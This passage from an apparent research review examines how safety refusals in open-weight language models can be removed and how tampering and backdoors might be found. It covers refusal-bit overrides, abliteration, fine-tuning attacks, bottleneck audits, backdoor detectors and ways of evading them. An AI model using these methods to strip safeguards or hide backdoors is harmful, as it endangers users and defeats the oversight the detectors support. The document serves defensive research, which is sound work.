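| Manually, to "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Manually, to "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |
| By the model | 32–33% | 99.5% |

The bit has both control and breadth, so it is a decision bottleneck by design. With the bit set to "safe", the model still refused 39 percent of harmful prompts, so some refusals don't depend on it. Those refusals probably come from the original model's safety training. Someone who overrides the bit therefore gets back roughly the original model, which still has some safeguards.

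When the model set the bit itself, attacks on three sets of harmful questions succeeded about 2 percent of the time on average, down from 24 percent for the original model. Some of that improvement comes from the model also refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Accuracy on school math problems fell from 36 to 24 percent, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to a lack of math in the training data.

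The bit could be a useful control for a company that keeps its weights private. Staff could record the decision on each request, find cases where the classifier was wrong and correct them without retraining the whole model, although the bit wouldn't show why the classifier made each decision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that manual control also lets someone bypass the safeguard, and say that a deployed model would need restrictions on access to the bit.

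A developer cannot enforce those restrictions once the weights are public. Anyone could set the bit to "safe", and further training might make the later layers ignore it. The model could then answer a harmful request while the bit still read "unsafe", so the bit's value in an altered copy would be poor evidence of what the model does. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

The explicit bit saves an attacker the work of finding the decision. That matters more for a model whose developer has made refusal hard to remove than for ordinary open-weight models, where abliteration already takes little effort. A developer could also add a readable bit to a model with redundant refusals, but if the bit can switch off refusal, it would let an attacker bypass the redundancy.

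### What redundancy protects against

Redundancy is best supported as a defence against attacks that delete known components or directions. In the experiments with staged neuron deletion and repeated direction removal, a new search of the trained model still found much less to exploit. However, an attacker can change methods. ART held the harm score to 0.16 under ordinary direction removal, but an automated search for an effective edit raised it to 0.60.

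Young's comparison of five older open-weight models with newer ones also gives mixed results. After direction-based removal, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. With a method that optimises the edit without estimating a direction, the range was 26 points less to 34 points more. The second range comes from one run per model, and the study did not establish how refusal was organised in any of the models.

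Redundancy can help against attacks that leave all the redundant parts in place, but not reliably. When Coalson and Hong tried prefilling, their defended Llama-3 8B continued with harmful content 84 to 88 percent of the time, while the same defence held the rate to at most 5.5 percent in three other models. Srivastava and Panda similarly argue that an attention head with misdirected attention keeps adding a misleading signal.

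The single-neuron override that Kazemi and colleagues found would be another useful test, because deleting neurons during training doesn't train a model to work with a neuron stuck at an abnormal value. The main experiments on these defences did not include it.

Further training is a more serious problem. A fine-tuning attack can adjust every pathway at once, so spreading refusal over ten pathways doesn't force the attacker to defeat each one separately. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks from their evaluation, as did Brugere and colleagues. The closest measurement comes from Kuo and colleagues, whose training against abliteration did not make fine-tuning attacks any less successful. Their result covers one defence on one model, but it agrees with the experiments on freezing layers.

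Spreading refusal over more components also doesn't stop an attacker from inserting a backdoor, because the backdoor doesn't have to use the components behind the original decision. A backdoor that suppresses refusal might still be harder to plant if the redundancy increased the lead of refusal tokens over compliant ones, because the backdoor would then need a larger effect. Redundancy would offer no obvious protection against a backdoor that changes the answer to an ordinary request.

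## Could an audit list a model's bottlenecks before its weights are released?

An audit could probably list the components that most affect a few chosen behaviours, and for an 8-billion-parameter model the search would take hours. The list would be incomplete because it would cover only the behaviours tested and could miss components that compensate for one another. It also isn't clear what a developer should do with the result. Researchers have not yet shown that a model is easier to attack when fewer components control its decisions, and few developers of open-weight models report any tests for tampering.

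### What the auditor would do

The auditor would start by choosing behaviours, such as refusing to help with a crime, and collecting perhaps 200 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair should be as similar as possible but still make the model behave differently. For refusal, one prompt might ask how to get into a neighbour's locked house and the other how to get into one's own. The auditor would also need a number to track, such as the difference between the logits of a typical first word of a refusal and of a helpful answer.

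The auditor would then rank every head and neuron by its estimated effect on that number, and check the top ones by removing or patching them. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also describes ranking components quickly and then confirming the ranking by ablation or patching. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that this check exposes unimportant components that rank too high, but not important ones that rank too low to be checked.

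Removal and patching could still overlook neurons like those that Kazemi and colleagues overrode to stop refusal, so the auditor should test overrides too.

The auditor would then test small groups of components against random groups of the same size. The model should write full answers in these tests, because an answer that begins by complying may still contain nothing harmful. In a hypothetical result, removing 12 particular attention heads might cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 20 percent and lower a general knowledge score by 3 points. Removing 12 random heads might cut refusals only to 97 percent.

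The bottleneck score for refusal would then be 12, the size of the smallest group the auditor found. This is an upper limit, since a longer search might find a smaller group. Scores for two models are comparable only if the auditors used similar prompts, the same thresholds and the same amount of searching.

### What it would cost to test everything

A model built like Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. That makes 459,776 components in total, of which 1,024 are heads and 458,752 are neurons. Testing each one alone on 200 prompts takes about 92 million forward passes (runs of the model on a prompt).

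Such an audit would be slow but feasible. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports timings for exact tests of single neurons in Gemma 2 9B that work out to roughly 150 to 260 tests per second. At that speed, 92 million passes would take four to seven days for each behaviour.

The number of components to test rises quickly if the auditor wants more detail. Kramár and colleagues count the same neuron at each token position as a separate component, so a single 1,024-token prompt means testing 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

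The 8B model's components form about 106 billion pairs, so testing every pair on 200 prompts would take 21 trillion passes, or more than 2,500 years at the faster speed. Testing only pairs of attention heads would be manageable, at about 105 million passes, but it would leave out every neuron.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of this work by estimating what patching would do. It multiplies the change in a component's output between the two prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the tracked number responds to a small change in that output:

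$$\text{Estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the component's outputs on the two prompts, and *M* is the tracked number. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is then (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2 logits.

The saving comes from the backward pass, a calculation also used in training, which gives the gradients for all components at once. As Kramár and colleagues explain, each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. The table applies these counts to an audit with 200 pairs. The cut-offs of 500 and 50 components are only examples.

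| Step | Passes |
|---|---|
| Estimate the effect of every component | 600 |
| Remove and patch the top 500, one at a time | 200,000 |
| Remove every pair among the top 50 | 245,000 |
| Test every component alone | 92 million |
| Test every pair | 21 trillion |

The first three steps would take between half an hour and an hour in total at the speeds measured on Gemma. Writing and judging full answers would take longer.

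*Weight Patching* (2026), which transfers components' weights between models, reports a similar speedup. Exact tests of heads took hundreds to thousands of seconds, while the gradient version took a few seconds and still found a substantial share of the most important components. Both used about the same amount of memory, so an auditor would still need hardware that can hold the model.

### Where the estimates go wrong

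A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but patching often makes a large one. Attention is a common source of error in these predictions. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives 99.75 percent to one of them. A small change in the tokens' attention scores barely changes that percentage, so the gradient is close to zero. If patching from the other prompt swaps the two scores, the head's attention to that token drops by 99.5 percentage points, but the gradient predicts a drop of only about 3.

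Kramár and colleagues found a different problem that arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent makes it −9.9 and shrinks the estimated total to +0.1, so the component could fall far down the ranking.

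Recalculating the attention step exactly fixes the attention problem and adds less than two forward passes per pair of prompts. The fix for cancellation adds one backward pass per layer, or 32 in this example. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it, and an audit with 200 pairs could probably skip the cancellation fix.

Attribution patching estimates still have large errors in some cases. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the estimates with the results of actual patching for 14 model-task pairs. For the five most important components, the average error was 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1 8B, it was about 20 percent on two tasks and 53 percent on factual recall.

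An audit depends mostly on whether the estimates still rank the important components near the top. On one GPT-2 task, the estimates identified 95 percent of the 20 most important heads. One head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by its estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. An auditor who checked only the top 20 components would miss such a head, but one who checked the top 500 would probably catch it.

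Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how later parts of the network respond to the change. They correct for this by also calculating how the gradient changes. On Llama-3.1 8B, the most accurate version they tested cut the error from 20 to 4 percent on a task of choosing between two names, but only from 53 to 49 percent on factual recall. A simpler version took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on their larger models, so an auditor might reserve it for components whose estimates look unreliable.

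Estimates for late components aren't always more accurate than those for early ones, even though fewer layers follow them. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with real patching in two models that control robots. In one model, the two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.95. In the other, the estimates increasingly understated the effects in later layers, and for one type of change they had the wrong sign. An audit of late bottlenecks should therefore use real patching to check some late components, even if their estimated effects are small.

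A few exact tests can also improve the estimates for components the auditor doesn't test. Zhang, Zheng and Wang noticed that, on a single prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction. They tested a small sample of neurons exactly, added the sample's median error to all the untested estimates, and used the remaining tests on the neurons with the largest estimated effects. With 256 exact tests per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17 to 26 percent, compared with using the same computing time to test only the neurons with the largest estimated effects.

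The sample has to include ordinary neurons, because calculating the correction only from neurons with large estimated effects increased the error in eight of nine settings. The correction also does little to improve the top of the ranking, because both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. At the reported speeds, processing 200 prompts this way in a 32-layer model would take roughly two to four hours.

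### What the list would miss

Kramár and colleagues provide a partial check for components that the ranking missed. They set aside the top-ranked components and patch many random groups of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of groups that include it with that of groups that don't. This gives a probable upper limit on the effect of any one missed component. An auditor might report, for example, 99 percent confidence that no unlisted component changes the logit difference by more than 0.3.

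The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, but they don't when one component compensates for another. Testing pairs among the top 50 components would miss any compensating pair with a member outside the top 50.

Averaging over prompts can hide other components. Kramár and colleagues found some that had a real effect only when the prompt contained a particular name. Such a component is unlikely to be a bottleneck for a broad behaviour, but it could control a narrow and important one, such as how the model treats requests about one chemical. The auditor would find it only by deciding in advance to test that behaviour. A hidden trigger would be even harder to find, because the test prompts almost certainly wouldn't contain it.

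The audit can also miss a bottleneck by testing the wrong kind of unit. A search of attention heads alone can't find a controlling neuron, and even a thorough search of heads and neurons can miss a direction in the residual stream that many components write to. A model could therefore get a reassuring bottleneck score and still be easy to abliterate, so the audit should also test known refusal directions.

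Finding a small group of components that controls a behaviour is strong evidence of a bottleneck, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. The auditor should report how many components and groups they tested, and repeat the search with different prompts. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that the results of one gradient-based method vary with the prompts and settings. If the second search produces a very different list, the first probably reflects its prompts more than the behaviour.

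Even a perfect list of bottlenecks would measure only how exposed a model is to having its existing behaviours suppressed. An attacker inserting a new behaviour can use dormant neurons, which the list would rank near the bottom.

### What developers test now

Few developers report testing how well their models withstand tampering, let alone searching for bottlenecks. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation.

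| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of tampering | 1 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 |

Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. They also didn't judge how well the safeguards worked. For some models, they found only one to three sentences about data selection.

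OpenAI tested gpt-oss for tampering before release by adversarially fine-tuning it, and it is reportedly the only frontier open-weight model with published results from such a test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting versions performed worse than o3, a proprietary OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. In biology, they slightly outperformed other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would cause limited additional harm.

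METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method behind these tests but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights. The tests are a good example of evidence for a release decision because they measure what someone could do with an altered model rather than how the original behaves.

Casper and colleagues took their sample on 15 October 2025, so it doesn't cover newer open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 or Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December 2026. Developers may have started testing for tampering more often since October 2025.

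A July 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls for testing models' resistance to abliteration before an open release. It argues that developers now measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish the results. It also cites a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that directed agencies to adopt a voluntary measure by 1 August. Developers can test resistance to abliteration, or run the malicious fine-tuning tests that the Singapore Consensus recommends, without knowing which components control refusal.

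### Which release decision could the score change?

A developer's decision to release an ordinary open-weight model should depend on whether the model would be acceptably safe without refusals, not on its bottleneck score. Fine-tuning removes refusals so cheaply that the developer has to assume someone will do it, even if the model scores well.

The score could be more useful for deciding whether a model is ready for release or needs more training. Suppose two versions have similar capabilities and refuse equally often, but one neuron can switch off refusal in the first, while no small group of neurons seems able to in the second. The developer could reasonably release the second, or train the first to refuse without that neuron and repeat the audit. The benefit would be modest, since either choice would mainly make the simplest edits less effective.

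A score could matter more if a developer releases a model because a defence makes it hard to fine-tune. That decision depends on attackers having no easier way to remove refusal, so an audit that found one would undermine the case for release. Abliteration, for example, got around a defence built to resist harmful fine-tuning.

### Would the score predict how hard a model is to attack?

The score would be most valuable if it could replace some of the attacks developers would otherwise have to run. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in training method, learning rate and number of steps. The main comparison by Hossain and colleagues took 7,560 trials. An audit that took a few hours per model would be a useful first check if it predicted the results of such trials.

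However, final attack success varies little between models, so an audit would have little to predict. In the Hossain study, every undefended model with 7 to 8 billion parameters had a worst harm score between 0.86 and 0.90 and an average score across malicious attacks between 0.82 and 0.85. If one of these models had a bottleneck of five components and another had one of 500, their final scores would hardly reflect the difference.

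A useful validation study would record how many harmful examples, training steps and trial runs an attacker needs to reach a fixed level of harm while preserving the model's general abilities. The number of examples is a promising measure because freezing layers made a large difference only when the attacker used very few examples.

The researchers would have to account for existing differences between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harm score of 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so it would seem easy to attack whatever its internal structure. Model family also matters, since safety-trained versions of Qwen3 generally had lower harm scores after tampering than versions without that training, but the pattern was reversed in Llama 3. The researchers would therefore need to test whether the bottleneck score predicts how hard a model is to attack better than simple facts such as its size,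 family and original refusal rate.

The small number of models is another difficulty. With 21 independent models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Many of the 21 models in the Hossain study come from the same families, and five are defended versions of Llama-3 8B, so they aren't independent and the real threshold would be higher.

A more direct test would be to train several versions of one model that spread refusal to different degrees. One team would calculate the bottleneck scores, and another would attack the versions without seeing the scores. If attacks took more effort on the versions with higher scores, and extra safety training that didn't spread refusal had no such effect, the score would probably measure something relevant to security.

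The score seems more likely to predict how hard it is to tamper with a model by deleting or editing components than by fine-tuning, since neither training against abliteration nor freezing layers stopped fine-tuning attacks. A score that predicted only the difficulty of deletions and edits could still help a developer compare defences, but it would be a poor guide to a model's overall tamper resistance.

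### Would publishing the list help attackers?

Publishing the list for an ordinary open-weight model would probably help attackers only a little, because anyone with the weights can run the same search. If the four or five hours of computing in this example ran on one graphics processor at $3 an hour, the search would cost about $15 per behaviour.

The list would be more dangerous for a large model that takes a lot of compute to search, or for one whose defences make fine-tuning difficult. It would also save an attacker the work of designing prompts and interpreting the results, which may require more skill than running the search. A company that keeps its weights private also has reason to protect the list, because an insider with access to them could use it to choose a small edit.

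If the audit kept the list secret, outside researchers couldn't check whether the components control the behaviour, and companies that run the model couldn't monitor them for signs of interference. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the scores and how much searching the audit did, but identify the components only to trusted evaluators. Attackers could still use the scores to see which models look easiest to edit, but users would also have a reason to ask for a better-defended version.

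## Can tampering be recognised in the weights afterwards?

Tampering is usually easy to recognise if the auditor has a trusted copy of the original model, because comparing the two files shows every weight that changed, though not whether a change is malicious. Without such a copy, detectors have caught most edits of the kind they were built for, but they flag so many clean models that nearly all alarms in a large public collection would be false. Detection is hardest for an auditor who can only query the model, and under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors are impossible to find that way.

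### Comparing a file with the original

If a republisher claims to offer an exact copy of a released model, an auditor can test the claim by subtracting the official weights from those in the suspect file. Any nonzero difference means the claim is false, however small the edit is and however normally the model behaves. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 had almost no measured side effects. But the threshold for flagging a row of weights was a change three standard deviations above the average row's, and the most heavily altered row was 226 above it.

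Checks that don't compare individual weights would probably miss many such edits. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an AI system planted backdoors that barely changed benchmark scores. Weight norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix, would not have helped much either. Of the 17 edits that spread across a whole matrix, 10 changed even the most affected matrix by less than 1 percent of its norm.

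Some errors were also not apparent from overall accuracy. On ordinary reviews from a site not used for editing, the error rate of the edited versions of Llama-3.2 1B rose by 0.73 percentage points for positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points for negative ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell by only 0.09 points, although about 46 predictions flipped in each test set. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting errors for each class separately and testing close variants of possible triggers.

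They measured these changes without running a detector, but a direct comparison with the original weights would have exposed all 18 edits. In one run on SmolLM3-3B, for example, the edit made tiny changes to 22.47 million of the 22.54 million weights in one matrix and changed nothing else in the model.

The comparison is less conclusive when the publisher says it fine-tuned the model. Tanveer tested this with three altered versions of Llama-3.2 3B: one with a directly edited backdoor, one with a trained backdoor and one with harmless fine-tuning. The weight check flagged all three. Their largest row changes were 20.4, 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations above average, respectively, so the harmless version looked almost the same as the version with the trained backdoor. To tell them apart, an auditor has to work out what the changes do.

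### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Two studies from November 2026 tried to detect tampering from the weights. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, made more than 1,400 fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small model. Some had a backdoor, so when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, they wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong host. A script compared each copy's weights with those of the trusted base model, without running any text through either model, and wrote a one-page summary of the tokens that the weight change affected most.

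GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent.

The verdicts depended on the right evidence. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the 47 models, but it still flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. When the brief allowed the redirect, Astra flagged only one. Taking the brief into account is a useful advantage over a detector that only gives a score, since one customer may request a change that would be an attack on another.

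The method worked much less well on changes that Bulut hadn't designed the page to show. Astra caught 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, 2 of 16 with harmful changes proposed by another AI, and none of 12 that altered one character of the host name. It also caught none of 48 backdoored adapters.

Running the models worked at least as well. Bulut had the base model and each fine-tuned copy process the six example tasks, then gave Astra a list of the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor still tended to make the wrong host more likely. With this list, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

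*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger instead of its effect. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary, then compares each score with the same token's scores in a few clean fine-tunes. Suppose "and" scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean ones, while "walnut" scores 6 in the suspect model and averages 2 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Walnut" is the better candidate despite its lower score, because it is eight standard deviations above its clean average, while "and" is exactly at its own.

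This adjustment is essential because even unrelated clean fine-tunes give similar raw scores, with a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three backdoors, the adjusted scores identified a trigger token for all three, while the raw scores identified none. In the main test, the method's top-ranked token, out of about 50,000, was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. These backdoors were in two very small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium.

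Khilar then tried to evade the method. It still worked in 12 of 14 cases when training left the first few layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when Khilar also disguised those layers with harmless changes. But it failed in all 16 cases where Khilar kept the backdoor out of every layer the method reads and disguised those layers. In eight of those 16, the disguise did not weaken the backdoor, which still worked every time.

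The method also failed on both backdoors tested when the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. This training didn't make the backdoor less effective or the model less accurate. In each of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but no longer overall. Reporting several candidates might therefore help, although Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

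It is also unclear whether such methods work on large models. Khilar cites a study of another weight-based detector, designed for adapters, whose AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would score 0.5. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available.

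### Examining a file without a reference

Tampering can be much harder to recognise without the original model for comparison, because the auditor has to know what an edited model generally looks like. Bulut describes an earlier experiment in which a frontier AI received pairs of fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models individually, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models.

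Zeng and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on their own attack, Lazarus, which rewrites a few dormant neurons in the final layer. The test included 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. Two AI auditors each had up to two hours per checkpoint to inspect the weights and run the model, with no reference model and no hint about where an edit might be.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
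|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model as tampered with, so a flag was strong evidence of tampering in this test. Neither was good at ruling tampering out. Astra never called a model clean, and Claude called 41 percent of the edited checkpoints (47) clean.

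Zeng and colleagues also built a simple statistical detector from five measurements of neurons in the final layer. Two of them, suggested by the AI auditors' work, detect neurons with unusual weight norms. The other three detect patterns that the Lazarus method tends to produce. After fitting the detector on 151 checkpoints, they tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 percent). The two norm measurements alone also caught 32 edited checkpoints, but they wrongly flagged 10 of the clean ones.

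These results probably overstate how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar model. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models. Zeng and colleagues split the checkpoints at random within the edited and clean groups, so versions of the same model almost certainly appeared in both the fitting and test sets. The detector may have partly learned to identify those three models. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, since 3 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 26 percent.

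Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, looks for a backdoor by running the model. It tries rare and special tokens in different prompts and checks whether the output contains a suspicious request, such as one to start a program or download a file. It never carries out these requests. An optional reference model can add evidence.

In a test on 22 model files, the scanner identified four of the five backdoored files and labelled the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so it cleared no model and an auditor could not use that label to tell the fifth backdoored file from the clean ones. The "backdoored" verdict was more useful because it came with a candidate trigger and the request that the trigger produced, which an auditor could check.

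No clean file received that verdict, but with only 17 clean files, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16 percent. Tanveer also refined the scanner's rules using some of the same files, so the results don't show how well it would work on new files.

A different scanner has done better on trained backdoors. Khilar cites *Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 paper by Bullwinkel and others, whose scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It also has to run the suspect model, and it searches for inputs that capture an unusual amount of the model's attention.

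### How many alarms would be real?

A hub such as Hugging Face would have to scan a huge number of models, and probably very few of them have altered weights. Suppose one checkpoint in 1,000 does, and the hub scans 100,000 with a detector as accurate as the one built by Zeng and colleagues. Of the 100 altered checkpoints, it catches about 91. Of the 99,900 clean ones, it flags about 9,670. The share of alarms that are real is:

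$$\frac{91}{91 + 9{,}670} \approx 0.9\%$$

So more than 99 percent of the alarms are false, even though the detector catches more than 90 percent of edits. The table shows how the share of false alarms changes if altered checkpoints are more common.

| Share of checkpoints altered | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% |

The detector is therefore most useful when the auditor already has a reason to suspect tampering, such as an anonymous publisher or an unexplained change to a file. A hub could use it as a first filter to reduce 100,000 checkpoints to about 9,760 for a check that takes more work, though it would miss about nine altered checkpoints.

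Bulut's method would do somewhat better. If one model in 1,000 were altered, its error rates imply that nearly 4 percent of alarms would be real. But the method needs a trusted base model and dozens of clean fine-tunes for comparison, and the calculation assumes that every attacker uses the kind of backdoor the method detects best.

At this rate of tampering, a detector that catches 91 percent of edits could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,100 if half its alarms are to be real. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false-alarm rate is this low, researchers would have to test it on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm, far more than any of these studies used. The real rate of tampering is also unknown, since the Hugging Face scan described earlier looked for malware, not altered weights.

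### Does looking at late layers help?

Zeng and colleagues' detector reads only the final layer, which helps against attacks that edit late layers. Lazarus makes its changes in that layer, and Liu and colleagues' AI editor nearly always chose it too. An auditor with little time and no reference model could reasonably start there.

But finding nothing would be very weak evidence that a model is clean, because attackers can put a backdoor elsewhere. A scan of the final layer's neurons would miss both the one mid-layer backdoor from Liu and colleagues and Tanveer's edit to Phi-2, which left every neuron unchanged. The backdoored adapters in Bulut's study changed only attention weights, so the part of the page that examined the final MLP was empty. This helps explain why Astra missed all 48.

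Early and late layers also reveal different things about a trained backdoor. Khilar found triggers in roughly the first third of the layers, while Bulut's most informative table came from the final MLP and showed what the backdoor made the model write. This fits Gaperon, where early heads detect the trigger and the last MLP changes the output. An auditor who reads only the late layers might learn what a backdoor does but not what triggers it.

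Scanning more layers can help a statistical detector find an edit, but it also increases the risk of false alarms. In one of the models Khilar tested, a scan of layers 14 to 18 ranked a trigger token first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it because some of the added layers produce high scores even in clean models.

An auditor who has an exact reference copy doesn't have this problem. Comparing every weight takes little compute, and a clean copy matches the reference exactly, so it can't cause a false alarm.

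Finding a trace of a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The changes to those weights had revealed the trigger, but the model didn't need them to respond to it.

### When the auditor can only ask questions

A customer who uses a model through a company's website or API can't inspect its weights. They can only send prompts and look for strange answers. To find a backdoor directly, they would have to guess the trigger or something close to it.

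Some backdoors can be detected by sampling the model's outputs without using the trigger. Tanveer sampled 39 outputs from the model with the trained backdoor, and 31 contained the phrase it was supposed to produce only when triggered. None contained the trigger. The same test on the directly edited model revealed neither the trigger nor the planted text. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model of each kind, but the difference is plausible, since a model might repeat text from its training data and a direct edit requires no training on the planted text.

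Mathematics also limits what queries can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then secretly sells applicants a service that gets the model to approve their applications by making tiny changes to them, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

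"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model contains a hidden check for a valid signature in the input, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signatures can't be forged, an auditor without the key and with a realistic amount of computing power can't find even one input on which the altered and original models disagree, no matter how often they query both.

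Many backdoors with simple triggers are less well hidden than this, because the triggers also work in slightly altered form, which gives an auditor more chances to find them by accident. The proof also doesn't rule out detection from the weights, where the signature check itself might be visible.

### Backdoors that even the weights don't reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second, stronger result for two simple kinds of model. In this case, the auditor sees all the weights and the training data, and still can't tell a backdoored model from an honest one. Formally, let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. For every efficient test *A* that tries to identify backdoored models,

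$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\right| \approx 0$$

The test outputs 1 when it raises an alarm. According to the formula, this happens almost equally often for both kinds of model, so an alarm does not indicate which kind is being tested. "Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

The attacker in this proof follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the key. For random Fourier feature models, the proof assumes that certain problems from lattice cryptography are hard to solve. For networks with a single hidden layer, it assumes that a particular kind of faint pattern is hard to find in random data.

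Both kinds of model are far simpler than a transformer. The theorem applies to a dishonest trainer, such as an insider who controls training from the start, when no clean version exists. It doesn't cover someone who edits and republishes a model that already has a trusted public version, because comparing the two versions would reveal the edit, however well it was hidden.

Later papers have extended these limits. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition to models deliberately rewritten to hide how they work. Developers don't normally release open-weight models in this form. According to Khilar, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to pretrained image models.

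*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor in a large class of deep networks so that the honest and backdoored versions are statistically almost identical. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help an auditor tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, but this isn't the same as making a language model run a command.

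*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for backdoors planted only by labelling training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn this rule by running the same training, so an attacker cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

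Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This result doesn't give an ordinary auditor a way to find a backdoor, because the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger it. Kaneko suggests these could come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident. The result also doesn't cover direct weight edits, since an editor can write a rule into the model without teaching it through examples. Neither side of this theoretical debate settles whether an auditor without a reference model can always find edits like Lazarus.

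### What signatures and declared bases can prove

Keeping a record of where a model came from is an alternative to searching it for a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest, a document that lists a model's origin, its earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. If recipients get the signer's public key from a source they trust, a digital signature lets them confirm who signed the model and detect any later change, including replacement of the file on its way to them.

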